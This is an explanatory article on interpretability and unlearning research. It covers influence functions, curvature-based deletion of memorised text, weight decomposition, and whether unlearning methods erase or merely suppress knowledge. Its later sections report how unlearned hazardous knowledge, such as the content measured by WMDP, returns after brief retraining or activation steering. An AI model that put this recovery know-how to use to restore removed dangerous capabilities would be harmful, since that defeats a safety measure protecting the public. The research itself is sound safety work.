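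Retraining experiments provide the best evidence for influence functions. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied how small language models learn 15 grammatical patterns, such as using "themselves" rather than "herself" after a plural subject. For each pattern, they set aside sentences that contained it and used EK-FAC to rank the rest of their Wikipedia corpus by influence. They then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model from the same initial weights.

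For all 15 patterns in each of five models, removing these sentences reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3 points.

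The selected sentences were 4.7 times as likely as random ones to partly match the pattern's grammatical structure. This supports the expectation that general grammatical knowledge depends on many sentences that share a structure, even when they don't contain the pattern itself. It also shows that a high-ranking group of sentences can matter when a model is trained from scratch, even though influence estimates differ from the results of retraining.

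But Dai and colleagues validated influence estimates for large groups of documents, while the spread test needs accurate shares for individual ones. Errors in those shares can cancel out across a group of 60,000 documents and still make the effective number meaningless. A researcher who suspects a lookup should therefore retrain the model without the documents that contain the answer, including near-copies, and compare the result with that of removing a similar random group.

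### From an answer to a unit

Influence functions trace a model's answer to training data, and that answer depends on the whole network. Even if documents containing 36 + 49 = 85 are the main influence on the model's answer to that sum, the 15 neurons in the invented example could apply a rule while other units store the total. Conversely, the answer could depend mostly on documents about addition in general while the neurons store a few exceptions.

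Researchers can narrow an influence analysis to only some of the weights. Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, Grosse and colleagues could divide a document's influence among them. Most of the influence was in the upper layers for memorized quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics and programming. These are averages over many units, so we can infer little about what a neuron does from its layer. Leaving out most of the network can also hide memorization. Feldman and Zhang found that a shortcut, retraining only the last layer, failed completely to detect memorized examples.

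Another way is to change what the formula measures, from the loss on an answer to any other number that changes smoothly with the weights, such as a unit's activation. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the query's gradient with the gradient of activation along a chosen direction inside the model. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on data that mixed harmless examples with bad medical advice or other flawed material, then ranked the examples using a direction associated with "evil" answers. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced evil answers more than removing those selected by the other methods they tried.

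Their method identifies training data that makes a direction more active, but a unit can be active without affecting the answer. For a localized circuit, a better quantity would be the circuit's contribution to the answer:

$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{answer}) - \log p_{\text{ablated}}(\text{answer})$$

The second term is the log probability when the circuit's units are switched off. The influence of a training document on *f* estimates how much the document strengthened the answer's dependence on those units. In the invented example, a researcher could calculate this influence for 36 + 49, 79 + 16, and a control such as 27 + 38, whose total also ends in 5.

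If the 15 neurons store individual sums, documents containing 36 + 49 should strongly influence the neurons' contribution to that sum but not to 79 + 16. If the neurons apply a rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9, the same documents should influence their contribution to both sums but not to 27 + 38. Similar wording could also make the documents influence both, so all three sums should appear in the same formats in the training data.

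Both the influence estimates and the ablation add uncertainty to this calculation. If other units take over when the 15 neurons are off, *f* will be small even if the neurons normally supply the answer. Zeroing the neurons instead of replacing their outputs with averages could also change which documents rank highest.

Researchers have only begun to apply influence functions to units. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes the effect of training data on internal components as largely unexplored. Besides ranking documents, it changes the training data and checks how the change affects the way circuits form. The same check would be useful for the 15 neurons, but a retrained network may put the same computation in different neurons. Researchers would have to locate the relevant units again in each new network before attributing them to the removed documents.

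## Weight directions used by many inputs or by few

Influence functions use the curvature of the loss to predict how a model's weights would change if the training data changed. Curvature can also show which directions in the weights matter for the model's performance across many inputs. One might expect a general mechanism to use these directions, and a memorized lookup to use directions that matter for only a few inputs.

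### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Loss curvature is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move in a given direction. If the loss is roughly level at the trained weights, a small step of size *δ* in a direction with curvature *h* raises it by about

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{2} h \delta^2$$

With a step of 0.1, a curvature of 1 adds 0.005 to the loss and a curvature of 100 adds 0.5.

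Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. A slight disturbance can destroy an exact stored answer but tends to spare one that follows from a broad pattern. *TACO* (2026) reports a similar contrast for image generators, in which curvature rises steeply for memorized images near the end of generation and only mildly for others. But it doesn't measure curvature over the weights, and neither did two of the main earlier studies, which changed the inputs instead.

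In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that the directions most involved in memorization were flatter than those involved in general abilities, in both their language models and their image classifiers. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of the earlier studies because those studies measured one example at a time, while Merullo and colleagues averaged over many.

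Suppose researchers measure curvature on 1,000 examples. A shared direction has a curvature of 1 on each of them, so its average is 1. A private direction has a curvature of 100 on one memorized example and 0 on the other 999, so its average is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The private direction's curvature is therefore 100 times the shared direction's on the memorized example, but only a tenth of it on average.

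Averaging dilutes the private directions. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel in the average, which is less accurate because their measure of curvature is never negative.

### Sorting a weight matrix with K-FAC

The Hessian for a single weight matrix with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), the method on which EK-FAC builds, replaces it with two smaller matrices, with a total of 17 million entries here. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses the same approximation to place new edits in low-curvature directions, where they should do little damage to a model's other behavior.

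Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to delete low-curvature directions in five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each chosen MLP weight matrix, record the activations *a* that enter it and the gradients *g* of the loss at its output.
2. Average the products of all pairs of activations to form a matrix *A*, and do the same with the gradients to form *G*. These are covariance matrices, except that nobody subtracts the averages first.
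3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. Each eigenvector *v<sub>j</sub>* of *A* is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue *μ<sub>j</sub>* measures how strongly typical activations use it. Each eigenvector *u<sub>i</sub>* of *G* is a direction in the output, and its eigenvalue *λ<sub>i</sub>* measures how strongly the loss responds to it.
4. Pair every *u<sub>i</sub>* with every *v<sub>j</sub>*. Each pair is a component of the weights that reads from *v<sub>j</sub>* and writes to *u<sub>i</sub>*, with an estimated curvature of *λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>*.
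5. Rank the components by this product, keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

In symbols, the original weight matrix is

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

and the edit sets *C<sub>ij</sub>* to zero wherever *λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>* is too low. For example, if the input eigenvalues are 5 and 0.2 and the output eigenvalues are 4 and 1, the four products are 20, 5, 0.8 and 0.2. The largest accounts for 77% of the total, so an edit that keeps at least 60% of the curvature deletes three of the four components.

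The procedure does not need a list of memorized passages, because it calculates the gradients from answers sampled from the model's own predictions. But Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how much to delete.

### Recitation after the edit

The main test used OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. Merullo and colleagues edited three of its 32 layers and compared their method with two others. The first, BalancedSubnet, is a supervised method that learns which MLP weights to switch off so that the model loses a list of memorized passages but keeps other text. The second uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to break a weight matrix into components ranked by size, then deletes the smallest without using any data.

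The researchers gave the models 64 tokens from memorized training passages and checked whether the models reproduced the next 48 exactly. They also tested whether the models could complete the last eight tokens of famous historical quotes, which none of the methods had used. The table includes perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token (lower is better).

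| | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Historical quotes recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed quotes much better than BalancedSubnet did, so its effect isn't limited to a particular set of passages. But SVD did almost as well without using curvature, and exact recitation is easy to disrupt. If a model got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce 48 tokens in a row only about 9% of the time. A small, general loss of precision could therefore explain much of the drop in recitation.

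Measurements inside the unedited model give evidence more specific to curvature. At the input to one MLP layer, the flattest half of the directions was 23.1% more active on memorized text than on other text, while the sharpest tenth was 26% more active on the other text. Sorting directions by SVD produced a less orderly pattern.

The edit also worked well on an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with 10% wrong labels. After the edit, the network gave the wrong label it had learned for 3.5% of the mislabeled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network evidently still contained much of the information it needed to give the right answers, as did the addition networks of Du and colleagues.

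### Facts and arithmetic between recitation and reasoning

Merullo and colleagues also tested the edited language model on tasks that don't involve reciting text. The table shows how much of the unedited model's performance remained:

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
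| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

One comparison uses the same trivia questions with and without a relevant Wikipedia article. The edited model kept 95% of its original accuracy with the article and 83% without it, so the edit impaired recall more than it impaired reading or answering questions.

In mathematics, the edit seems to impair calculation more than reasoning. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote out the same steps and correctly calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. The original model then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260, but the edited one got 220.

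This doesn't show that the edit deleted a stored sum. The products 4 × 20 and 2 × 80 seem at least as likely to be memorized as a sum of three numbers, and the model still got those right. Merullo and colleagues also caution that the two models' answers are not always so similar.

The ranges in the table cover only some benchmarks, and some other results fall outside them. The K-FAC edit reduced accuracy on a test of multi-step arithmetic from 29.2% to 11.6%, or 40% of the original. BalancedSubnet left accuracy there at 27.2%, although it suppressed recitation of the training passages about as well. A model can therefore lose the ability to recite many passages without losing much arithmetic, so the K-FAC edit probably deleted something required for arithmetic but not for reciting those passages.

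### Rarely used is not the same as stored

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may be damaged because the model memorized the problems, or because precise calculation needs directions that few other inputs use. They acknowledge that low-curvature directions could contain "precise and sophisticated structure", such as the circles and helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Goodfire, the company behind the study, likewise associates low curvature with memorized content "and other rarely-used patterns" in its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*.

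How often a model uses something and whether it is a stored answer are separate questions:

| | Many inputs use it | Few inputs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | The capital of France | One person's phone number |
| Rule | Attending to the previous token | Adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 |

Average curvature helps distinguish the columns, but not the rows. After the edit, for example, accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on naming countries' largest cities barely changed. A model has to store both kinds of fact, because the name in the question seldom reveals the answer. The facts that survived were mostly of kinds that occur more often in text, although the researchers estimated frequency from a related model with different training data.

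The same problem would affect the invented example. Suppose that 100 out of a million training texts add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that an email signature appears in another 100. If a rule for the sums and a store for the signature each have a curvature of 10 on their own 100 texts and 0 elsewhere, both average 0.001 over all the texts, so an edit that deletes one would delete the other.

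Deleting low-curvature directions also does not guarantee that memorized text is gone. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed all memorized text, and they expect that it could return after further training. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that changes in directions with low curvature during relearning fade more slowly.

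### Measuring how many examples use a direction

A low average doesn't even prove that few inputs use a direction. An average of 0.1 over 1,000 examples can come from one example with a curvature of 100 or from 1,000 examples with a curvature of 0.1 each. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, distinguish these cases with a participation ratio. If *c<sub>i</sub>* is the curvature that example *i* contributes in a direction, the ratio for *n* examples is

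$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2}$$

This is the effective number of examples divided by *n*, the total number of examples. The effective number is calculated like the effective number of documents in influence studies. The result is 1/1,000 in the case with one sharp example and 1 in the case with 1,000 equal ones.

Bernstein and colleagues calculated the curvature within each layer of small image classifiers exactly, without the K-FAC approximation. One network had trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. In its first layer, the participation ratio fell by a factor of about ten from the sharpest directions to the flattest. The photographs contributed most to the sharp directions, and the noise images contributed most to the flat ones. When the researchers kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in that layer, the network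 classified photographs almost as well as before but gave the memorized labels for fewer than 30% of the noise images.

These results support the curvature account, but the same edit failed in the network's last layer, where accuracy on photographs and noise images rose and fell together. In a second network, trained with wrong labels on 10% of the photographs, mislabeled and correctly labeled images contributed in the same proportion to sharp and flat directions. Memorized answers therefore aren't always stored in directions that few examples use.

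Keeping the sharpest directions of the second network could still favor true labels over memorized ones, but the result depended on the data used to measure curvature. When Bernstein and colleagues edited all the layers together, the separation was clear if they measured curvature only on correctly labeled images, but broke down if they included the mislabeled ones. This limits the method's use on ordinary models, because researchers usually don't know which examples to leave out.

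Another experiment tested whether other examples also use a memorized example's directions. The researchers found the sharpest directions for one image and deleted them from the network. Deleting nine directions for a noise image lowered average accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so those images must have shared some directions. After nine directions were deleted for a mislabeled photograph, the network still gave the wrong labels for 99.8% of the whole mislabeled set.

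They also showed in a simplified mathematical model that weak but useful features can blend with memorized noise. In that case, deleting the flattest directions also harms performance on new inputs. This supports the concern that an edit aimed at memorization could delete a rule that contributes only a little to a model's overall performance.

In the invented example, a researcher could measure curvature separately on sums the model trained on and on held-out sums. If a direction stores particular trained sums, it should be sharp on those and nearly flat on the held-out ones. If it contributes to a rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9, it should be sharp on both. As in the held-out test, the model would first have to answer the held-out sums correctly.

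### Splitting weights into subcomponents

A K-FAC component may combine parts of several mechanisms, because K-FAC's directions come from averages over all inputs and must be at right angles to each other. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead use adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which trains a set of components so that each input needs as few of them as possible.

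VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, as a K-FAC component does, but the directions don't have to be at right angles. Training repeats four steps:

1. A second neural network estimates how important each subcomponent is for the model's output at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
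2. The method weakens or deletes subcomponents that have low importance, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.
3. It measures how far the resulting output differs from the original model's output.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the importance estimates to reduce that difference. It also penalizes high importance values, and subcomponents that matter for many tokens, to encourage sparse use.

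The method is "adversarial" because of the combinations of subcomponents it tests. For example, two subcomponents with opposite effects might seem unimportant when the researcher deletes both, even though deleting either one alone would change the output. Testing many combinations reveals that they matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They set a limit of 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were used. An average token required 205 of these, or 2.1%. Raising the limit didn't increase the number in use. In two other decomposition methods, which imitate the model's MLPs with artificial features, the number of features in use grew with the limit.

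The number of subcomponents that a prediction appears to need depends heavily on how strict the test is. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers deleted all but six subcomponents, this rose to 0.895. But when they deleted only some of the others, it could fall below 0.0005, because some of those that remained could push the model toward other words. A set chosen to withstand such partial deletions had 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability could fall to 0.443. A small circuit found by deleting everything else may therefore omit most of the units involved, which is another reason not to infer memorization from a small number of units.

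The full decomposition isn't completely robust either. The harmful deletions found by a short search changed the output moderately, but those found by a search 16 times as long changed it drastically. Some subcomponents that VPD treats as unimportant must therefore affect the output.

### Whether rarely used subcomponents are lookups

Any decomposition method could mislead by creating one component for every training text. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a "giant lookup table" that would reproduce the model's outputs without explaining how the model computes them. VPD discourages this by requiring the output to stay the same whether unneeded components are present, absent or partly present. Components created for other texts would interfere with the output.

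This makes it less likely that VPD's description is a lookup table, but it doesn't show that the model contains no lookups. If a model stores an answer that few inputs need, a faithful decomposition should include that answer. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of the knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, which a model needs on some prompts and could lose without harm on others. A narrow grammatical rule is also needed on some prompts and not on others.

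The examples that Bushnaq and colleagues examined look more like narrow rules. One pair of subcomponents directs attention from verbs such as "is" and "seems" back to an earlier "it". The pair often does this even when the verb has nothing to do with that "it", which may be in a previous sentence. We would expect such mistakes from a crude rule, but not from a list of memorized phrases. The six subcomponents for "her" still worked when the researchers replaced "princess" with "lady".

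Several other subcomponents in one matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. When the researchers changed what one of these subcomponents writes, the model predicted a surprised face, ":o", after many different emoticon beginnings. This suggests a heuristic that covers a class of inputs. The researchers chose the example because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the example isn't representative of the other 10,000 or so subcomponents.

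VPD could also miss stored answers. It learns from samples of text, and an answer that matters for only one rare passage might seldom affect those samples, so the weights that store it could end up in the remainder or mixed into other subcomponents. The subcomponents don't include everything, since without the remainder they perform slightly worse than the original model. With all of them active, they match its performance after 82% of its training.

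It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They showed a language model four texts in which one subcomponent was active and a fifth in which a different one was active, and asked it to pick out the odd one. The language model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Their own method, which links each component to a recognizable pattern in the model's activations, scored 62%. A component that is easy to interpret could still be a lookup, for example if it is active only on one person's name.

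Bushnaq and colleagues did not compare training inputs with held-out inputs. Their model would suit this test because it was trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. A researcher could delete subcomponents that matter for few tokens, then compare how much the model's performance drops on passages from the training data and on new passages of the same kind.

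## Edits that hide a behavior and edits that erase it

After Merullo and colleagues deleted low-curvature directions from OLMo-2, the model stopped reciting most of its memorized passages, but they expected that further training could bring the text back. The same doubt applies to any edit that makes a behavior disappear. The edit may be a removal, which erases the information behind the behavior from the weights, or a suppression, which leaves the information there but keeps it from affecting the output.

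Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. The forget set contains examples of what it should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Many studies use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge would score about 25% by chance.

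In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) say a model has achieved "true forgetting" only if it is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves this.

### How the main methods change a model

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse: it adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Gradient difference also trains on the retain set, to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. It minimizes

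$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where *λ* sets the importance of the retain set. The loss on an answer has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can continue to change the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces this problem by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original. Let *r* be the probability of a forget-set answer in the current model divided by its probability in the copy. NPO minimizes

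$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

which has the same gradient as gradient ascent multiplied by 2*r<sup>β</sup>*/(1 + *r<sup>β</sup>*). With *β* = 1, this factor is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the answer has become 100 times less likely, so the updates fade out. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is similar but also makes an acceptable alternative answer more likely. All these losses depend only on the model's output. A low probability for the answer satisfies them, whatever information remains in the weights.

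Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead scrambles activations inside the model. It minimizes

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's activation, *x<sub>f</sub>* and *x<sub>r</sub>* are texts from the forget and retain sets, *u* is a random direction, and *c* and *α* are constants. On forget-set topics, later layers then receive something close to noise. But the model must still recognize those topics in order to scramble them, and layers that the method doesn't change may still contain the facts.

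Localized methods use similar losses but change only units that a researcher has linked to the behavior. They can also hide an answer, for example if the chosen units carry it to the output and other units store it.

The invented addition example can illustrate the difference. Suppose the 15 neurons add 6 points to the logit of 85 after "36 + 49 =", and the closest wrong answer, 84, has a logit of 4. An unlearning method could weaken the 15 neurons or train other neurons to work against them:

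| | From the 15 neurons | From inhibiting neurons | Logit of 85 | Logit of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| After removal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| After suppression | 6 | −5 | 1 | 4 |
| Suppression, later weakened | 6 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

Removal and suppression produce the same test result. But if later training weakens the inhibiting neurons, 85 becomes the top answer again without the model having to relearn the sum.

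### Neurons that block an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this pattern in a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights after making it unlearn facts about celebrities. They estimated the influence of each neuron on an answer as

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}$$

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *P* is the probability of the answer. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means that it inhibits it. If unlearning removed the facts, positive influence should shrink. For most methods, the growth in negative influence was substantially larger than the drop in positive influence, as in the suppression row of the table.

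These are estimates based on gradients, so they don't prove that the inhibiting neurons cause the forgetting. The researchers therefore designed a method called SSIUU, which adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever negative influence changes. If inhibition is what makes unlearning fragile, facts should return less easily after SSIUU. They retrained each unlearned model on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested it on others. In a separate test, they retrained it on ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on facts for which every model had scored zero after unlearning:

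| Method | Llama 3.2, some forgotten facts | Llama 3.2, unrelated text | Qwen 2.5, some forgotten facts | Qwen 2.5, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

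The most informative comparison is between gradient difference and SSIUU, which differ only in the penalty. With the penalty, recovery from retraining on forgotten facts fell from 48.1% to 14.8% in Llama and from 27.8% to 4.8% in Qwen. This is good evidence that inhibition makes forgotten facts easier to recover. But SSIUU doesn't erase everything. When Yang and colleagues retrained the Qwen model on 30% of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the rest rose to 29.4%.

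After unlearning, retraining on facts about one celebrity restores facts about another. A plausible explanation is that the facts are stored separately but suppressed by a shared mechanism. One rule that blocks answers about celebrities lowers the score on the whole forget set, so it may be easier to learn than hundreds of separate deletions. Weakening that rule would then restore all the answers together. In that case, unlearning would have added a heuristic on top of a memorized lookup and left the lookup largely intact.

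### What a probe can still detect

Researchers can also look for suppressed information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish texts a model had memorized from similar texts it had not. They tested each probe on a memorized text left out of the probe's training data, so the probe had to detect something that memorized texts share.

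In one experiment, a tiny transformer memorized nine invented secrets. The researchers edited it with MEMIT, a relative of ROME that can change many associations at once. The probability of reciting a secret fell from 0.98 to less than 0.0001, but the probe still classified every text correctly. They also trained the model to imitate a similar one that had never memorized the secrets. The two models then behaved almost identically, but at the best layer the probe was 92% accurate on the imitator and only 66% accurate on the model it imitated. This comparison is their strongest evidence that a trace of the secrets remained, because it includes a model that never had them.

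The probe, however, detects whether a text is memorized, not what comes next in it. In Pythia-70M, deleting the direction that the probe used at one layer hardly affected recitation, lowering the average probability of memorized tokens by at most about 11%. If the model can recite a text without this direction, finding the direction intact after an edit doesn't prove that the model can still recite the text.

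Some of the probe's success doesn't depend on memory. Its advantage over a control probe, which distinguished two sets of unmemorized texts, averaged 32 percentage points across layers in the trained Pythia-70M and 19 points in the same network with random weights. In the last layer, only the trained network showed an advantage.

A low probe accuracy can also be misleading. After one edit designed to make the probe fail, a newly trained probe put every held-out text in the wrong class. Reversing its answers would make them all right, so an accuracy of 0% is not evidence of complete erasure. Only an accuracy close to 50% suggests that this kind of probe can't detect anything.

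Rupa and Andy also tested a version of the tiny model that had memorized just one secret, to see how fast the secret returned after an edit. They edited the weights that determine what information attention heads copy, then trained the model on the secret again. It returned after one training step. When they edited other parts of the model instead, it took two or three steps. They report two steps for the unedited model, which is hard to interpret because that model could already recite the secret. They give no figure for a model that had never seen it. The edits clearly provided little protection, but a difference of one step can't show how much of the secret remained.

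Training the edited model on other text for 50 steps did not bring the secret back. Its probability stayed below 0.003. Suppression can therefore withstand ordinary use and some further training but still fail as soon as the training includes the secret.

### Resistance to recovery and broken models

A model may also fail to recover an answer because the edit has damaged it in general. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a measurement that helps to identify such cases. For each weight, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a set of texts, which indicates how sensitive the model's predictions on those texts are to that weight. If *F* is the list of these averages before unlearning and *F*′ is the list afterward, the structural change is

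$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert F - F' \rVert}{\lVert F \rVert} \times 100\%$$

They calculate this on the forget set, on related knowledge that the model should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia.

They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, with hazardous biology and cybersecurity as the forget set. They then briefly retrained 11 of the resulting models and measured how much accuracy on WMDP returned:

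| Condition after unlearning | Methods | Change on forget set | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | below 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Broken | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

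Recovery alone is a misleading measure of resistance, because the models that recovered least were those the edits had barely changed or had broken. The barely changed models had forgotten virtually nothing, so they had nothing to regain. Gradient ascent and RMU lowered the WMDP score by similar amounts, 55% and 48% of its original value. But gradient ascent broke the model, raising its perplexity on general text about 1,000-fold, while RMU left perplexity unchanged. The RMU model then regained 27 points, and the gradient ascent model regained almost none.

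Across the 11 models, those that had changed more on the forget set also tended to recover more later (rank correlation 0.65), which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger changes meant more thorough removal. The correlation is partly due to the difference between models that had forgotten something and models that hadn't. Among the five models that had changed but still worked, Adaptive-RMU recovered the most, even though it had changed less than RMU. With so few models, the measurement is more useful for identifying broken or unchanged ones than for predicting exactly how much knowledge will return.

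It also can't distinguish removal from suppression, as Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, because either can change the model's sensitivity. A large change also doesn't always mean a visible loss of accuracy. DPO changed the model more on related knowledge than on the forget set (17.8% against 7.6%), but accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value.

### Looking for knowledge without trying to recover it

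In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to detect suppressed knowledge directly from activations. They compared the activation for a question about a subject such as Harry Potter with the activation for the same question with the identifying names replaced. The difference should contain the model's associations with Harry Potter. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

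In ten language models, the differences were much more scattered for questions about invented authors than for questions about Harry Potter. Part of this contrast may come from the questions themselves, since the Harry Potter set concerns a single fictional world and the other set covers several unrelated people. After gradient ascent, one Llama model's answers shared no wording with the correct ones, but the scatter barely changed. This fits the other evidence that gradient ascent leaves much of a model's internal knowledge in place.

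Scatter predicted recovery less well. The researchers applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then tried to bring back the lost answers in several ways. More scatter went with less recovery when they put examples in the prompt (a correlation of about −0.5), but a related measure of scatter went with more recovery when they altered the model's activations (about 0.5). Peleg and colleagues suggest that prompting needs a single coherent direction, while methods that alter activations may work better with more directions to use. They have not tested that explanation, and until someone does, the amount of scatter alone can't establish that a subject is gone.

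### Whether better localization helps

If suppression happens because methods change the wrong units, targeting the right ones should help. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where edits work. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is because methods like causal tracing measure only the effect on the output, so they tend to find components that deliver an answer rather than the earlier ones that look it up.

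To find the lookup for athletes' sports, the researchers trained probes on each layer of three language models and chose the layers where the probes' ability to identify an athlete's sport improved fastest. These layers play the same role as the ones Google DeepMind isolated in Pythia 2.8B. The researchers then trained only the MLPs in these layers so that the models would give false sports for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they made the same edits by training an equal number of weights in components selected by causal tracing.

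Retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes restored as much as 63% of the lost information about the other half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The edits to the lookup layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing. Probes support the same explanation. A probe in the early layers could still identify almost all the original sports after edits guided by causal tracing, and it identified the fewest after edits to the lookup layers.

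These results are encouraging, but the relearning comparison was informative for only one of the tasks. When the researchers gave every basketball player a false sport, retraining on half the players restored the others regardless of which components had been edited, because the model could just learn to answer "basketball". On a broader set of facts, almost nothing returned after any of the edits. The edits also taught false answers, so slow recovery may partly reflect how well the model had learned the new answer rather than how completely it had lost the old one.

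LOCUS, described by Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, applies localization to hazardous knowledge. It has three stages:

1. Patch activations between a hazardous question and a harmless one on the same topic, in both directions, to find components that are necessary and sufficient for the hazardous answer.
2. Within those components, find the directions that distinguish hazardous from harmless questions. Weaken these directions, except where they overlap with directions that the model uses for other tasks.
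3. Train the selected weights to raise the loss on hazardous questions, leaving out changes that would most affect other tasks.

In Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its performance on other tests. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered WMDP accuracy to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of other performance, so LOCUS was more selective. Its forgetting was still incomplete, since guessing would give 25% and the edited model retained more than a third of its original advantage over guessing.

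Das and Roy found that 20% of the components accounted for about 58% of the effect on hazardous answers, with the rest spread widely. Changing 1% of the weights lowered WMDP accuracy to 41.2%. Changing 5% lowered it only a little further, to 38.8%, while the share of other performance retained fell from 96.1% to 91.8%. When they retrained models that started with about the same WMDP score, accuracy generally returned more slowly after LOCUS than after the other methods, but it still rose substantially. They describe this as greater resistance, not irreversible deletion.

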